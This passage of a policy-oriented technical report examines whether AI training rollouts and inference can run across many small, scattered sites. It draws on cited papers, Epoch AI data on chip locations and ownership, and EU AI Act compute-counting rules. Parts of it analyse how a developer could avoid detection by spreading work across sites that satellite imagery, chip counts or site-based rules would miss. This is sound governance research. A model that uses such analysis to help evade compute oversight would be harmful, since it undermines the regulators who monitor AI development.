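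At Cassano's ratio, a run on 100,000 chips would have 75,000 in one conspicuous place, compared with 20,000 at Khatri and colleagues' ratio. Better rollout software could therefore make reinforcement learning harder to hide, because it would shrink the part that developers know how to scatter. Real systems still fall well short of the ideal. Dzhulgakov spoke of moving half of a cluster elsewhere, rather than the quarter implied by Cassano's ratio. Developers who want small sites could also choose methods that need more rollouts.

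### What the largest developers have disclosed

The companies with the most computing power have said more about pretraining across sites than about reinforcement learning. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models describes training the largest one on chips in several data centres, kept synchronised over Google's own network. Ruan and colleagues cite both Gemini and Composer 2 as jobs that outgrew a single region, but the two have little in common technically, since Google's sites exchanged gradients at every update, whereas Cursor's exchanged finished rollouts and small files of changed weights. Google's later Decoupled DiLoCo run needed much less bandwidth but was an experiment on a far smaller model than Composer 2.

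OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 that it had pretrained the model in several data centres at once. That disclosure and Microsoft's account of its link between data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta both concern large facilities belonging to well-known companies. They refute the assumption that training happens at a single site, but are consistent with the looser assumption that it happens at a few conspicuous sites.

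The closest thing to a disclosure about xAI is Cursor's statement that the two companies were training their joint model on Colossus 2. This shows where most of the computing power is, but not whether rollouts also run elsewhere. Anthropic appears not to have published a comparable account of how it divides a training run between sites.

There are hints that some of these companies already spread their rollouts across sites. Patel and Kourabi reported that a laboratory, which they didn't name, was generating training data on chips left idle by customers. Cursor later described the same practice. Jaghouar and colleagues list Meta's Llama 4 among the large models whose developers ran rollouts and training at the same time. This removes one obstacle to separating them geographically, but it isn't evidence that Meta did so.

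Beyond that, any conclusion has to be drawn from what companies have not disclosed. The leading companies may keep reinforcement learning in one place because they have enough chips there, or they may routinely spread it across their data centres and see no reason to mention it. The Composer reports show that such omissions are weak evidence. Cursor gave the number of regions for one model but not for the next, which it built on the same base only two months later.

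## Running a reasoning model from several sites

An operator serving a finished model to customers doesn't have to send rollouts to a trainer or correct for stale ones. The weights may stay the same for weeks, so each site needs to receive them only once. After that, the traffic between sites depends on how the operator divides the work. It can send whole requests to different sites, which requires almost no communication between them. It can process prompts at one site and generate the answers at another, which requires transferring KV caches. Or it can split the model's layers between sites, which requires sending activations across the link for every token.

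### A full copy at every site

If every site holds a complete copy of the model, the operator can send a request to any of them, and only text has to travel. A 20,000-token answer is about 80 KB at four bytes per token. A site 10,000 kilometres away adds about 0.1 seconds to the wait for the first token but does not slow the tokens that follow.

Cloud companies already sell inference this way. *HACO* (2026), a paper on making AI agents more reliable, describes how Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers either keep their requests in one part of the world or let Amazon send them to any of its commercial regions. Amazon extended the worldwide option to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in September 2025, according to a notice cited in *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026). The customer sees a single service, but Amazon's activity log shows which region handled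 a request.

Sharing requests between regions also saves chips. *SkyWalker* (2025) points out that a provider serving each region separately needs enough capacity in each one for the local peak. Suppose two regions on opposite sides of the world each need 1,000 chips by day and 400 by night. Sharing requests between them would reduce the total number of chips needed from 2,000 to 1,400.

The main reason to keep a conversation at one site is its KV cache. Each new message comes with all the earlier text, and a site that still has the cache from the previous turn needs to process only the new part. SkyWalker's software therefore tries to send requests from the same user or session to the same place, and *KVCompass* (2026) describes a system that looks for matching caches on three continents. If the best site is full, another can always process the whole text again, although this wastes computation.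 *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports that eight H200 chips take 7.4 seconds to process 128,000 tokens with one of Moonshot's trillion-parameter models.

### Parallel attempts and teams of agents

An operator can use more computing power on a hard question in two ways, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls sequential and parallel. In the sequential method, the model reasons for longer in a single chain. Every token depends on the ones before it, so two sites can't write different parts at the same time. In the parallel method, the model makes many separate attempts, then the software takes the most common answer or a checker picks the best one. These attempts are as independent as the rollouts in a GRPO group.

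Suppose an operator wants 64 attempts at a question and has four sites. Each site makes 16 attempts and returns 16 short answers for a majority vote, or about 1.3 MB of text if a checker has to read the full reasoning. All four sites have to read the question, instead of just one. The extra reading can matter when attempts begin with long instructions or a whole code repository, and *Reducing Rollout Bottlenecks in Reinforcement Learning with NVIDIA Dynamo* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that they often do. Moonshot's model takes 1.84 seconds to read 32,000 tokens on eight H200s, so three extra readings of that length would use less than six seconds of one server's time. By comparison, writing a single 20,000-token answer at 40 tokens per second takes more than eight minutes.

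Some methods combine the two approaches by extending several partial chains of reasoning and dropping the weak ones. The sites must then exchange results each time the software chooses which chains to continue, but those results are also text.

A team of agents can be split across sites in the same way. Each agent has its own context and makes its own series of requests, and the agents coordinate through messages and shared files. One agent could write code in Ohio while another tests it in Finland. A message between them would take a fraction of a second, compared with minutes of work before and after it.

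Moving a single agent between sites makes much less sense. *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined six million requests from agents over three hours. More than 70% of the answers were 500 tokens or shorter, while the prompts in the paper's main example averaged 64,000 tokens. An agent that changed sites at every request would use far more computing power rereading its context than writing its answers. If each agent stays where its cache is, a project with thousands of agents could run at many small sites that exchange only text.

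### The size of a KV cache

An operator might still want to separate prefill (reading the prompt) from decode (writing the answer), because the two stages suit different chips. Wang and colleagues tested an unnamed chip that ran prefill at 81% of an H100 system's speed but decode at 210%. If an operator's best chips for each stage are at different sites, the prefill site has to send its KV cache to the decode site.

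The key and the value that each layer caches for a token are lists of numbers. The layer divides its work among several attention heads, which look for different relationships in the text, and groups of heads often share the same keys and values. The cache therefore takes up

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Meta's Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For each token, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the key-value cache takes up about 328 KB per token. The cache for a 32,768-token prompt is 10.7 GB and takes 8.6 seconds to send at 10 Gbps.

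DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed summary instead of separate keys and values for each attention head. The summary has 512 numbers per layer, plus 64 that record the token's position. At 2 bytes per number, 61 layers need 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. *KV-LTM* (2026), which works through these formulas for several models, adds that the memory saving depends on the software keeping the summary compressed.

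Newer hybrid models save more by keeping a growing cache in only some of their layers. The other layers store a fixed amount of information however long the text is. In Moonshot's Kimi Linear, 7 of the 27 layers have a growing cache, and together these caches take 8,064 bytes per token. The table includes the larger Moonshot model, which has a similar design. The figure for Llama 3.1 comes from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

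| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 32,768 tokens | Time at 10 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 516 KB | 16.9 GB | 13.5 s |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 328 KB | 10.7 GB | 8.6 s |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 70 KB | 2.3 GB | 1.8 s |
| Moonshot's internal model, 1 trillion | 22 KB on average | 0.74 GB | 0.6 s |

A model's design affects the size of its cache much more than its parameter count does. The Moonshot model has fourteen times as many parameters as the smaller Llama but needs less than a tenth of the cache.

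### Reading at one site and writing at another

Transferring the cache between sites hardly matters for a single reasoning problem. DeepSeek's maths questions averaged 122 tokens, which produce only 40 MB of cache even in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The cache grows by several gigabytes as the model reasons, but all of that growth happens at the site generating the answer, so it does not need to be transferred. Agents are harder to serve from several sites because their prompts are long and their answers are short.

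The greater difficulty is the combined traffic from many requests. *Prefill-as-a-Service* measures it by dividing the size of a prompt's cache by the time taken to read the prompt. With a 32,000-token prompt, one server with eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5, a model with a conventional cache, produces about 60 Gbps of cache, which would fill six 10 Gbps links. Moonshot's hybrid model produces 3.2 Gbps on the same hardware. Very long prompts need less bandwidth per server in the hybrid model because the time to read them grows faster than the cache.

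The Moonshot team applied this to 32 H200s at one cluster and 64 H20s at another, with about 100 Gbps between them. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with much less arithmetic speed than the H200. The H200s read only prompts with more than 19,400 new tokens, about half of all requests, and the H20s handled everything else. The link carried about 13 Gbps on average. The pair could serve 54% more requests than 96 H20s in one cluster, or about 15% more for the same money. If the H200s read every prompt, the gain fell from 54% to 16%. These are estimates from a formula that uses measured speeds for each stage. They are good evidence that the average traffic fits on an ordinary link, but weaker evidence of how the system would handle sudden peaks.

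Wang and colleagues ran a complete system across two data centres, though they don't say how far apart the sites were. One site processed prompts on 344 H100s, the other generated most of the answers on 256 H200s, and two 10 Gbps lines connected them. The model was DeepSeek-V4-pro, whose cache for 64,000 tokens is about 0.29 GB, a sixteenth of DeepSeek-V3's. Even so, a cluster processing 80 prompts of that length per second would produce more than 180 gigabits of cache per second.

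To reduce the traffic, the second data centre kept the caches from earlier requests and received only the new data. On average, this was a tenth of the total, but the share varied widely. In a test of the connection at 80 requests per second, half of the transfers took a quarter of a second or less, while one in a hundred took about 19 seconds or more.

The team used three servers in the first data centre as a relay to keep the slow transfers from delaying the answer. These servers began writing the answer while the cache was still being sent. They sent their tokens to the second data centre, which calculated the missing cache entries itself and took over. The relay wrote only 6.2% of the tokens. The table gives the wait for the first token of an answer.

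| Arrangement | Median | Exceeded by one request in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre, 704 H100s | 3.9 s | 10.4 s |
| Two data centres, no relay | 6.7 s | 18.3 s |
| Two data centres with relay | 4.2 s | 9.8 s |

With the relay, splitting the work made almost no difference to users. The two-site system also handled 11.5 requests per second, against 9.0 for the single data centre, and its hardware cost slightly less. But H200s are better than H100s at decode, so the comparison mixes the effect of distance with the benefit of better chips. Since 11.5 requests per second is far below 80, the result also doesn't show that 20 Gbps would be enough for a much busier service.

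Other designs would need changes to work over such a line. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), Moonshot's Mooncake software and DeepSeek's own system send the full cache to the least busy decode machine at every turn of a conversation. That works on the fast network inside a data centre. KVCompass tested separate prefill and decode machines in three regions, but kept both stages of each request in the same region.

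Splitting prefill and decode between sites doesn't make the sites any smaller, because both stages use every layer of the model and each site still needs a full copy of the weights. The operator also needs a faster link between the sites. Operators have good economic reasons to split the stages, but a developer trying to avoid attention would do better to run an independent full copy of the model at each site.

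### Dividing the layers between sites

A site too small for the whole model can hold some of its layers while other sites hold the rest, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. Suppose one site has the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model and another has the last 40. For each token, the first site runs its layers and sends the intermediate result to the second, which runs the remaining layers, picks the token and sends it back. The first site can't start on the next token until it receives this one.

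Each transfer is small, but each token adds a round trip between sites. If the sites are connected by 4,000 kilometres of fibre, a round trip takes at least 40 milliseconds. At that minimum, a 20,000-token answer takes an extra 800 seconds, or more than 13 minutes. A model that writes 40 tokens per second at one site would therefore need almost 22 minutes for the answer instead of a little over eight. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) explains that with a delay of 100 milliseconds in each direction, the model can't write more than five tokens per second, however fast the chips are.

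Splitting individual layers between sites would be far slower, because the machines would have to exchange results inside every layer. If each of the 80 layers needed just one 40-millisecond round trip, generating one token would take more than three seconds.

Since the delay affects each answer separately, the sites can work on other answers while one is in transit. A thousand answers at 15 tokens per second each still add up to 15,000 tokens per second. Memory limits how many answers can be in progress, because each needs its own cache. Prime Intellect works out when a pipeline is worthwhile for machines that could each hold a whole model. If a machine takes 20 milliseconds to produce one token for each answer in a full batch, two separate machines would each complete 50 steps per second. Joined in a pipeline with 100 milliseconds of delay in each direction, they could fit twice as many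 answers in memory as one machine but would complete only about 4.5 steps per second. Their total output would fall by a factor of eleven. Dividing the layers therefore makes sense only for operators that can't fit the model at one site.

In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided a 30-billion-parameter model among three consumer graphics cards and had it write 32 answers at once. Communication took 17.8% of the time when the cards were in a data centre and 56.6% when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

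Chen and colleagues' own system, BloomBee, divides the answers into smaller groups so that the chips can process one group while another is in transit. Prime Intellect had argued that this can't help in decode because the chips have to reload the weights for every group, but its calculation assumed no network delay. Chen and colleagues found no benefit on fast links, a 5% gain at 250 megabits per second and a 40% gain at 20 megabits per second. BloomBee's best result over the real internet, with machines in California, New Jersey and Canada, was 108 tokens per second across all answers. Each answer progressed at only 3.4 tokens per second, so a 20,000-token answer would take more than an hour and a half.

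Another remedy is to have a small model guess several tokens ahead. The large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake, so one trip through the pipeline can produce several tokens. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) reports that this raised the speed from 4.8 to 16 tokens per second with 50 milliseconds of delay per hop, and from 2.8 to 11.3 with 100. But the guesses add traffic. When Chen and colleagues tried this method with 32 answers at once over 250-megabit links, output fell from 95 to 75 tokens per second. Guessing ahead therefore helps most with a few urgent answers, and much less with a large batch on a slow connection.

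### SYNTHETIC-2

The best-known attempt to split a large reasoning model over the internet is SYNTHETIC-2, which Prime Intellect ran in the summer of 2025 to generate worked solutions to reasoning problems that developers could use to train other models. Anyone could contribute chips. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs joined over three days and produced four million solutions.

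The largest model was DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. At one byte per weight, its 671 billion weights take up 671 GB. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory and can hold the model, but a server with eight H100s has 640 GB and cannot. Prime Intellect's software could therefore run the model either on one H200 server or on a pair of smaller servers, each holding some of the layers. It grouped machines that were close together and similar in speed, which kept delays short but made the test less demanding.

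Prime Intellect extended its TOPLOC checks to groups of machines because a wrong result at any stage spoils the final answer. Its launch announcement, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), explains that a correct final result counts as evidence that every machine in the group did its part. If the check fails, the software replays the work stage by stage to find the first faulty machine, which loses its reward. The new version also makes the random choice of each token reproducible, so a contributor can't secretly substitute other text. Checking took about a twenty-fifth as much work as generating the solutions again, and the system wrongly penalised contributors only 37 times.

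Epoch AI lists SYNTHETIC-2 as an example of dividing a model between machines, but much of the project may not have needed this. The contributors included 49 complete H200 servers, each able to run the largest model alone, and Prime Intellect's sample configuration for DeepSeek-R1-0528 allows only this single-server arrangement. The project also used models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, which need far less memory. Prime Intellect doesn't say how many of the four million solutions came from divided models. SYNTHETIC-2 is therefore only weak evidence that dividing a model's layers over long distances is practical, though it strongly supports the view that a company can organise a large inference project on other people's machines.

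It was also an easy case in one respect, since nobody was waiting for any particular solution.

### How small a site can be

A site that holds a full copy of the model can be very small. Wang and colleagues needed at least three servers of eight H100s to run DeepSeek-V4-pro. Sastry and colleagues gave a figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 chips. At that ratio, the 24 H100s would draw about 30 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. A search for unusually large buildings or power connections would miss such a site, but matching one 20,000-chip cluster would take more than 800 of them.

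Small sites are also less efficient. The number of answers a site can write at once is roughly

(total memory − size of the weights) ÷ (tokens per answer × cache per token)

A site with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory. The 70-billion-parameter Llama takes up 140 GB, which leaves room for the caches of 46 answers of 32,768 tokens each. Prime Intellect estimates that an H100 needs to work on about 295 tokens at once before its arithmetic speed limits the main calculations. The site would therefore spend much of its time reloading weights for too few answers. Compressing the cache makes room for more answers, so model designs that make caches easier to send between sites also make small sites more useful.

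### How long people will wait

Wang and colleagues aimed to start 90% of answers within ten seconds and then write at least 20 tokens per second. A distant site with a full copy of the model easily meets both targets, because the distance adds 0.1 seconds only once per answer. Dividing the layers between sites makes it almost impossible to meet both. At 20 tokens per second, each token can take 50 milliseconds, and a 40-millisecond round trip for each token would leave only ten for the calculations.

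Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that users are often willing to wait longer for a better answer to a complex problem. No user is waiting for rollouts, synthetic training data or overnight document processing, so delay matters for this work only if it leaves expensive chips idle. The rollouts for Composer 2, for example, came from clusters on two continents. A rule based on the assumption that AI inference must run near its users would miss a large and growing part of it.

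### More copies to steal

Someone could steal the weights from any site that holds a full copy. If each site had a 1% chance of a theft in a given year, and the risks were independent, ten sites would have a 9.6% chance of at least one. In practice the risks are not independent, because the same software flaw could expose every site at once, in which case ten sites would be little worse than one. But local risks, such as a dishonest technician or an intruder with access to the machines, grow with the number of sites. A developer that rents capacity from several companies also has to trust the staff and security of each one.

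Reinforcement learning adds a further risk. A thief who had stolen one full copy of the model and could still read the sparse updates sent to the rollout workers could keep that copy up to date.

Dividing the model's layers among sites offers some protection against theft, since a thief at one site would get only part of the model. However, every token would require a round trip between sites, and the protection would fail if the same person could get into all of them. Developers that use strangers' machines have so far mostly avoided the problem by working with models whose weights were already public, as Prime Intellect did in INTELLECT-2 and SYNTHETIC-2.

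The companies with the most valuable secret weights therefore have a strong reason to keep them at a few well-guarded sites, even if the network would allow more. This reason does not apply to anyone running a model that is free to download.

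## Observations of where AI computing power is and what it does

Outsiders can estimate fairly well where companies keep their AI chips, because a data centre needs permits, a power supply and large cooling equipment that is usually visible from above. They have much weaker evidence about what the chips are doing. Most of the published figures on both questions come from Epoch AI.

### How outsiders count chips

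Epoch AI finds candidate sites in company announcements, permits and the queues of projects waiting for a grid connection, according to *The Build-out*, a Globaïa website that charts Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI then looks for the buildings in satellite images. Chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds that permits can show how many buildings a company plans, and that thermal images from drones help show when a site has started operating.

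The last step is to convert electrical power into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The result depends heavily on which chips a site uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts for its computing equipment but only 81,000 H100-equivalents. Chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, would provide about 200,000 with the same power. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure 80% of the time for the record-setting sites, and within a factor of 1.5 for other sites.

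Chip sales provide a separate estimate of the world total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data starts from Nvidia's reported revenue, which included $102.3 billion from computing products in the year to January 2025. That would be 3.4 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 4.1 million at $25,000. Nvidia's comments on which products sold well narrow the range. Most of the resulting estimates could still be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and chips may take weeks or months to start running after delivery.

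Sales figures also record only the first buyer, who may not keep the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The median estimate exceeds the computing power of any single AI data centre Epoch AI had identified at the time.

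### Concentration by site and by owner

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 99 sites in late November 2026. It counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. The table lists the five with the most computing power. The last column leaves out the electricity for cooling and other overheads.

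| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

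These sites are very large, but each holds a small share of the world's AI computing power. In an article in December 2025, Epoch AI put the total at 15.7 million H100-equivalents and the largest site, New Carlisle, at about 300,000, or 1.9%. Epoch AI later estimated that New Carlisle had already reached 470,000 six days before the article appeared.

| Date | Largest site | World total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
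| December 2025, first estimate | 0.30 million | 15.7 million | 1.9% |
| December 2025, later estimate | 0.47 million | 16 million | 2.9% |
| March 2026 | 0.69 million | 20.2 million | 3.4% |
| November 2026 | 1.48 million | about 40 million | about 4% |

The last total is an extrapolation. Companies bought about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, cumulative sales would have reached about 40 million by the end of September 2026. The largest site's share has therefore risen, but part of the apparent rise comes from a correction to the first estimate. The capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year, only slightly faster than the world total.

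Ownership of AI computing power is far more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share was about 14 million H100-equivalents. The five largest sites at the time held about 1.65 million, or 8% of the chips sold and 10% of those probably running. The five companies would have needed at least 30 sites even if each had been as large as New Carlisle.

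Google, the extreme case, owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Its largest site in Epoch AI's data, in New Albany, Ohio, held about 210,000, or about 4% of what the company owned. To cover most of the world's AI chips, an investigator would need to question five companies or inspect a very large number of buildings. By September 2026, Epoch AI had identified 86 sites containing an estimated 44% of the world total (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The share was 26% in March, but much of the increase may reflect a wider search.

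The 29% of chips outside the five companies came to almost 6 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what OpenAI was using. These chips belong to many owners, including Chinese companies and smaller cloud providers. Concentrated ownership is a good reason to start with the largest companies, but it doesn't rule out a large project elsewhere.

The company that owns AI chips is also not always the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's. In 2026, Anthropic rented all of xAI's older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A list of owners would have assigned those chips to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

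### How companies divide their computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The evidence behind these estimates varies a good deal, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
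|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of 1.9 GW of capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's total and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo, reported spending and the New Carlisle site |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's total and outside estimates of the laboratory's share |
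| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its known data centres |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million probably running. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, advertising and recommendation systems, and other kinds of AI. Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, including business customers' use of Gemini models. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used roughly half of its computing power for advanced AI and half for choosing posts and advertisements, but it later shifted its priorities towards advanced AI.

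The best evidence on how a single developer uses its computing power is about OpenAI. Reported figures imply that in 2025 it split its computing power about evenly between serving customers and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, research and development took a larger share. Epoch AI earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs of released models. It found a similar pattern at other laboratories.

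If that pattern continued in 2025, final training runs used less than half of OpenAI's research computing. Research was half of the total, so final runs used less than a quarter of it, or under 440,000 H100-equivalents on the December figures. The rest served customers or ran experiments, which a company can divide into separate jobs at different sites, although some of those jobs may be large. This is a rough upper limit that combines evidence from two years, but it suggests that a developer can spread most of its computing across sites without distributing any single training run.

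None of these estimates separates pretraining from reinforcement learning. Patel and Kourabi's judgement that laboratories spent little on reinforcement learning dates from mid-2025. Khatri and colleagues cite a tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, but that is a growth rate, not a share. These figures are therefore not enough to calculate how much of a leading company's training would be easy to move.

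The common unit, the H100-equivalent, also makes rollouts harder to track because it measures arithmetic, whereas decode depends mainly on memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count of H100-equivalents will therefore understate how quickly companies are gaining the ability to produce rollouts.

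### Why an image can't reveal the use

Answering a customer and generating a rollout are the same operation, so both can use the same servers, cooling equipment and power connection. A thermal image can help establish that the chips are running, but not which of the two they are doing, because the heat does not depend on where the software sends the text. Even a perfect count of the chips would not show what they are used for, because an operator can reassign them within hours, as Cursor did when few people were using its previous model.

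Images of a data centre may not show who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's power and names four types of Google chip that the site probably contains, but labels Google DeepMind's use of it "speculative". Epoch AI also projects that the site's computing power will rise 4.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents, while the electrical power for its computers rises only 1.7-fold. Most of that growth would come from better chips, which images can't show because they are inside the buildings.

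### Why companies spread out and still build very large sites

Limited electricity supply is the most obvious reason to use several sites. The publication *Transformer* cited predictions that a leading training run would need five gigawatts by 2030, and a company can find one gigawatt in each of five places more easily than five gigawatts in one. New grid connections take a long time to get, and power equipment is scarce. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines.

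Some developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power, which makes very large sites possible again. According to the same summary, builders had proposed 70 gigawatts of generation at data centres but were building only 5.6 gigawatts, nearly all of it in the United States. The IEA doubts that this is a good general solution, because it raises costs and makes the supply less reliable. One of OpenAI's planned sites, in Shackelford County, Texas, would draw two gigawatts from its own gas plant and have the computing capacity of 4.2 million H100s by the end of 2028.

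Access to power doesn't explain every decision about where to put computing capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI planned to expand its Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but moved the extra capacity to other locations. Microsoft has since arranged to use a 900-megawatt site next door, so it seems unlikely that the area had simply run out of power.

Chip shortages also spread a developer's work across sites. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that a shortage of the high-speed memory used in AI chips will last until at least the end of 2027. A developer that can't buy enough chips has to rent them wherever a cloud company has some. In April 2026, Anthropic signed expanded deals with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier, and it rented xAI's chips shortly afterwards. Using several sites also provides some protection against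 failures. Cursor's training job, for example, survived the loss of rollout workers.

Companies are still building giant sites, and Transformer takes this as a sign that training across long distances still loses enough efficiency to matter. That inference is reasonable for pretraining but weaker for reinforcement learning, since a company might want a giant site for one kind of work and then use it for everything. Epoch AI also points out that an owner may not run a whole site as one cluster, even if a network connects all of its servers.

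Companies are adding more sites and making the largest ones bigger. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then projects about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion site by January 2028.

### The scale of decentralised networks

Decentralised training over the public internet is tiny by comparison. The largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 was Covenant AI's Templar, which performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. A leading data centre could perform about 300 times as many. Templar was doing the work of about 1,500 H100s, assuming each achieves 30% of its peak speed.

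The computing used in the largest decentralised training runs grew about 600,000-fold from 2020 to 2025, or roughly 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for leading models. The largest decentralised runs still used only about a thousandth as much computing as the leading ones, and Epoch AI calculated that they would need about five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued.

Epoch AI forecasts that training runs on decentralised networks won't match the leading ones this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network is a more generous comparison. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site, but its owners earn money directly by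 running it. From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

Merging work from many participants would put them further behind. Epoch AI estimates that using DiLoCo with eight groups of machines is equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. Extending that relationship to 10,000 groups, which Epoch calls a naive calculation, gives a factor of six. Reinforcement learning could avoid much of this loss by keeping the trainer in one place, but participants would still have to supply the chips for the rollouts.

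The forecast concerns how much hardware independent participants are likely to contribute, so it has little bearing on a well-funded organisation that wants to use many small sites. The chips missing from ownership records also have much more computing power than any volunteer network. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than 400 times Templar's.

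## What laws and proposed laws count, and where they look

Spreading chips over several sites changes a developer's legal position under some rules but not others. The EU, California and New York count the computing used to develop a model, wherever it took place. A US order, since revoked, also counted the computing power a company had wired together in one data centre. Export controls apply to individual chips, and proposed rules would require checks on the customers who rent them.

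### Adding up a model's training

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. Fines for breaking these rules became possible in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

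The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts towards a model's total training compute. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a model is trained on synthetic data that isn't public, the total includes "the forward passes used to generate the data, including discarded data". A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should therefore count the compute used to generate all 100.

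The guidelines don't name rollouts, but a rollout is text that a model generates for its own training, so the rule almost certainly covers it. All sixteen attempts at the divisor problem would count, and so would a group that the trainer discarded because every attempt failed. They would count whether they came from one building or from Macs in four countries. Without this rule, the count for INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning would have left out about 82% of the work.

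Some computing stays out of the total:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training a separate model to score answers or predict scores
- evaluating the finished model
- experiments that fail and whose results the developer discards

The exclusion for score-predicting models favours proximal policy optimisation, which trains such a model, over GRPO, which needs more rollouts instead. A developer could in theory publish its rollouts to benefit from the exclusion for public data, but this would give competitors free training material. The exclusion for failed experiments is harder to police, because discarded rollouts count while abandoned experiments don't, and the developer decides which label applies.

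*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to counting synthetic data at all. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and can't isolate the computing behind the parts they keep. This objection is reasonable for pretraining, where the data may come from many old projects, but it is weaker for reinforcement learning because the software already tracks which rollouts it generated and which version of the model wrote them. Counting discarded data also removes the need to isolate the part the developer kept.

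A count in FLOP is still lenient towards rollouts, because they use chips inefficiently. One method in the guidelines estimates the total as

number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

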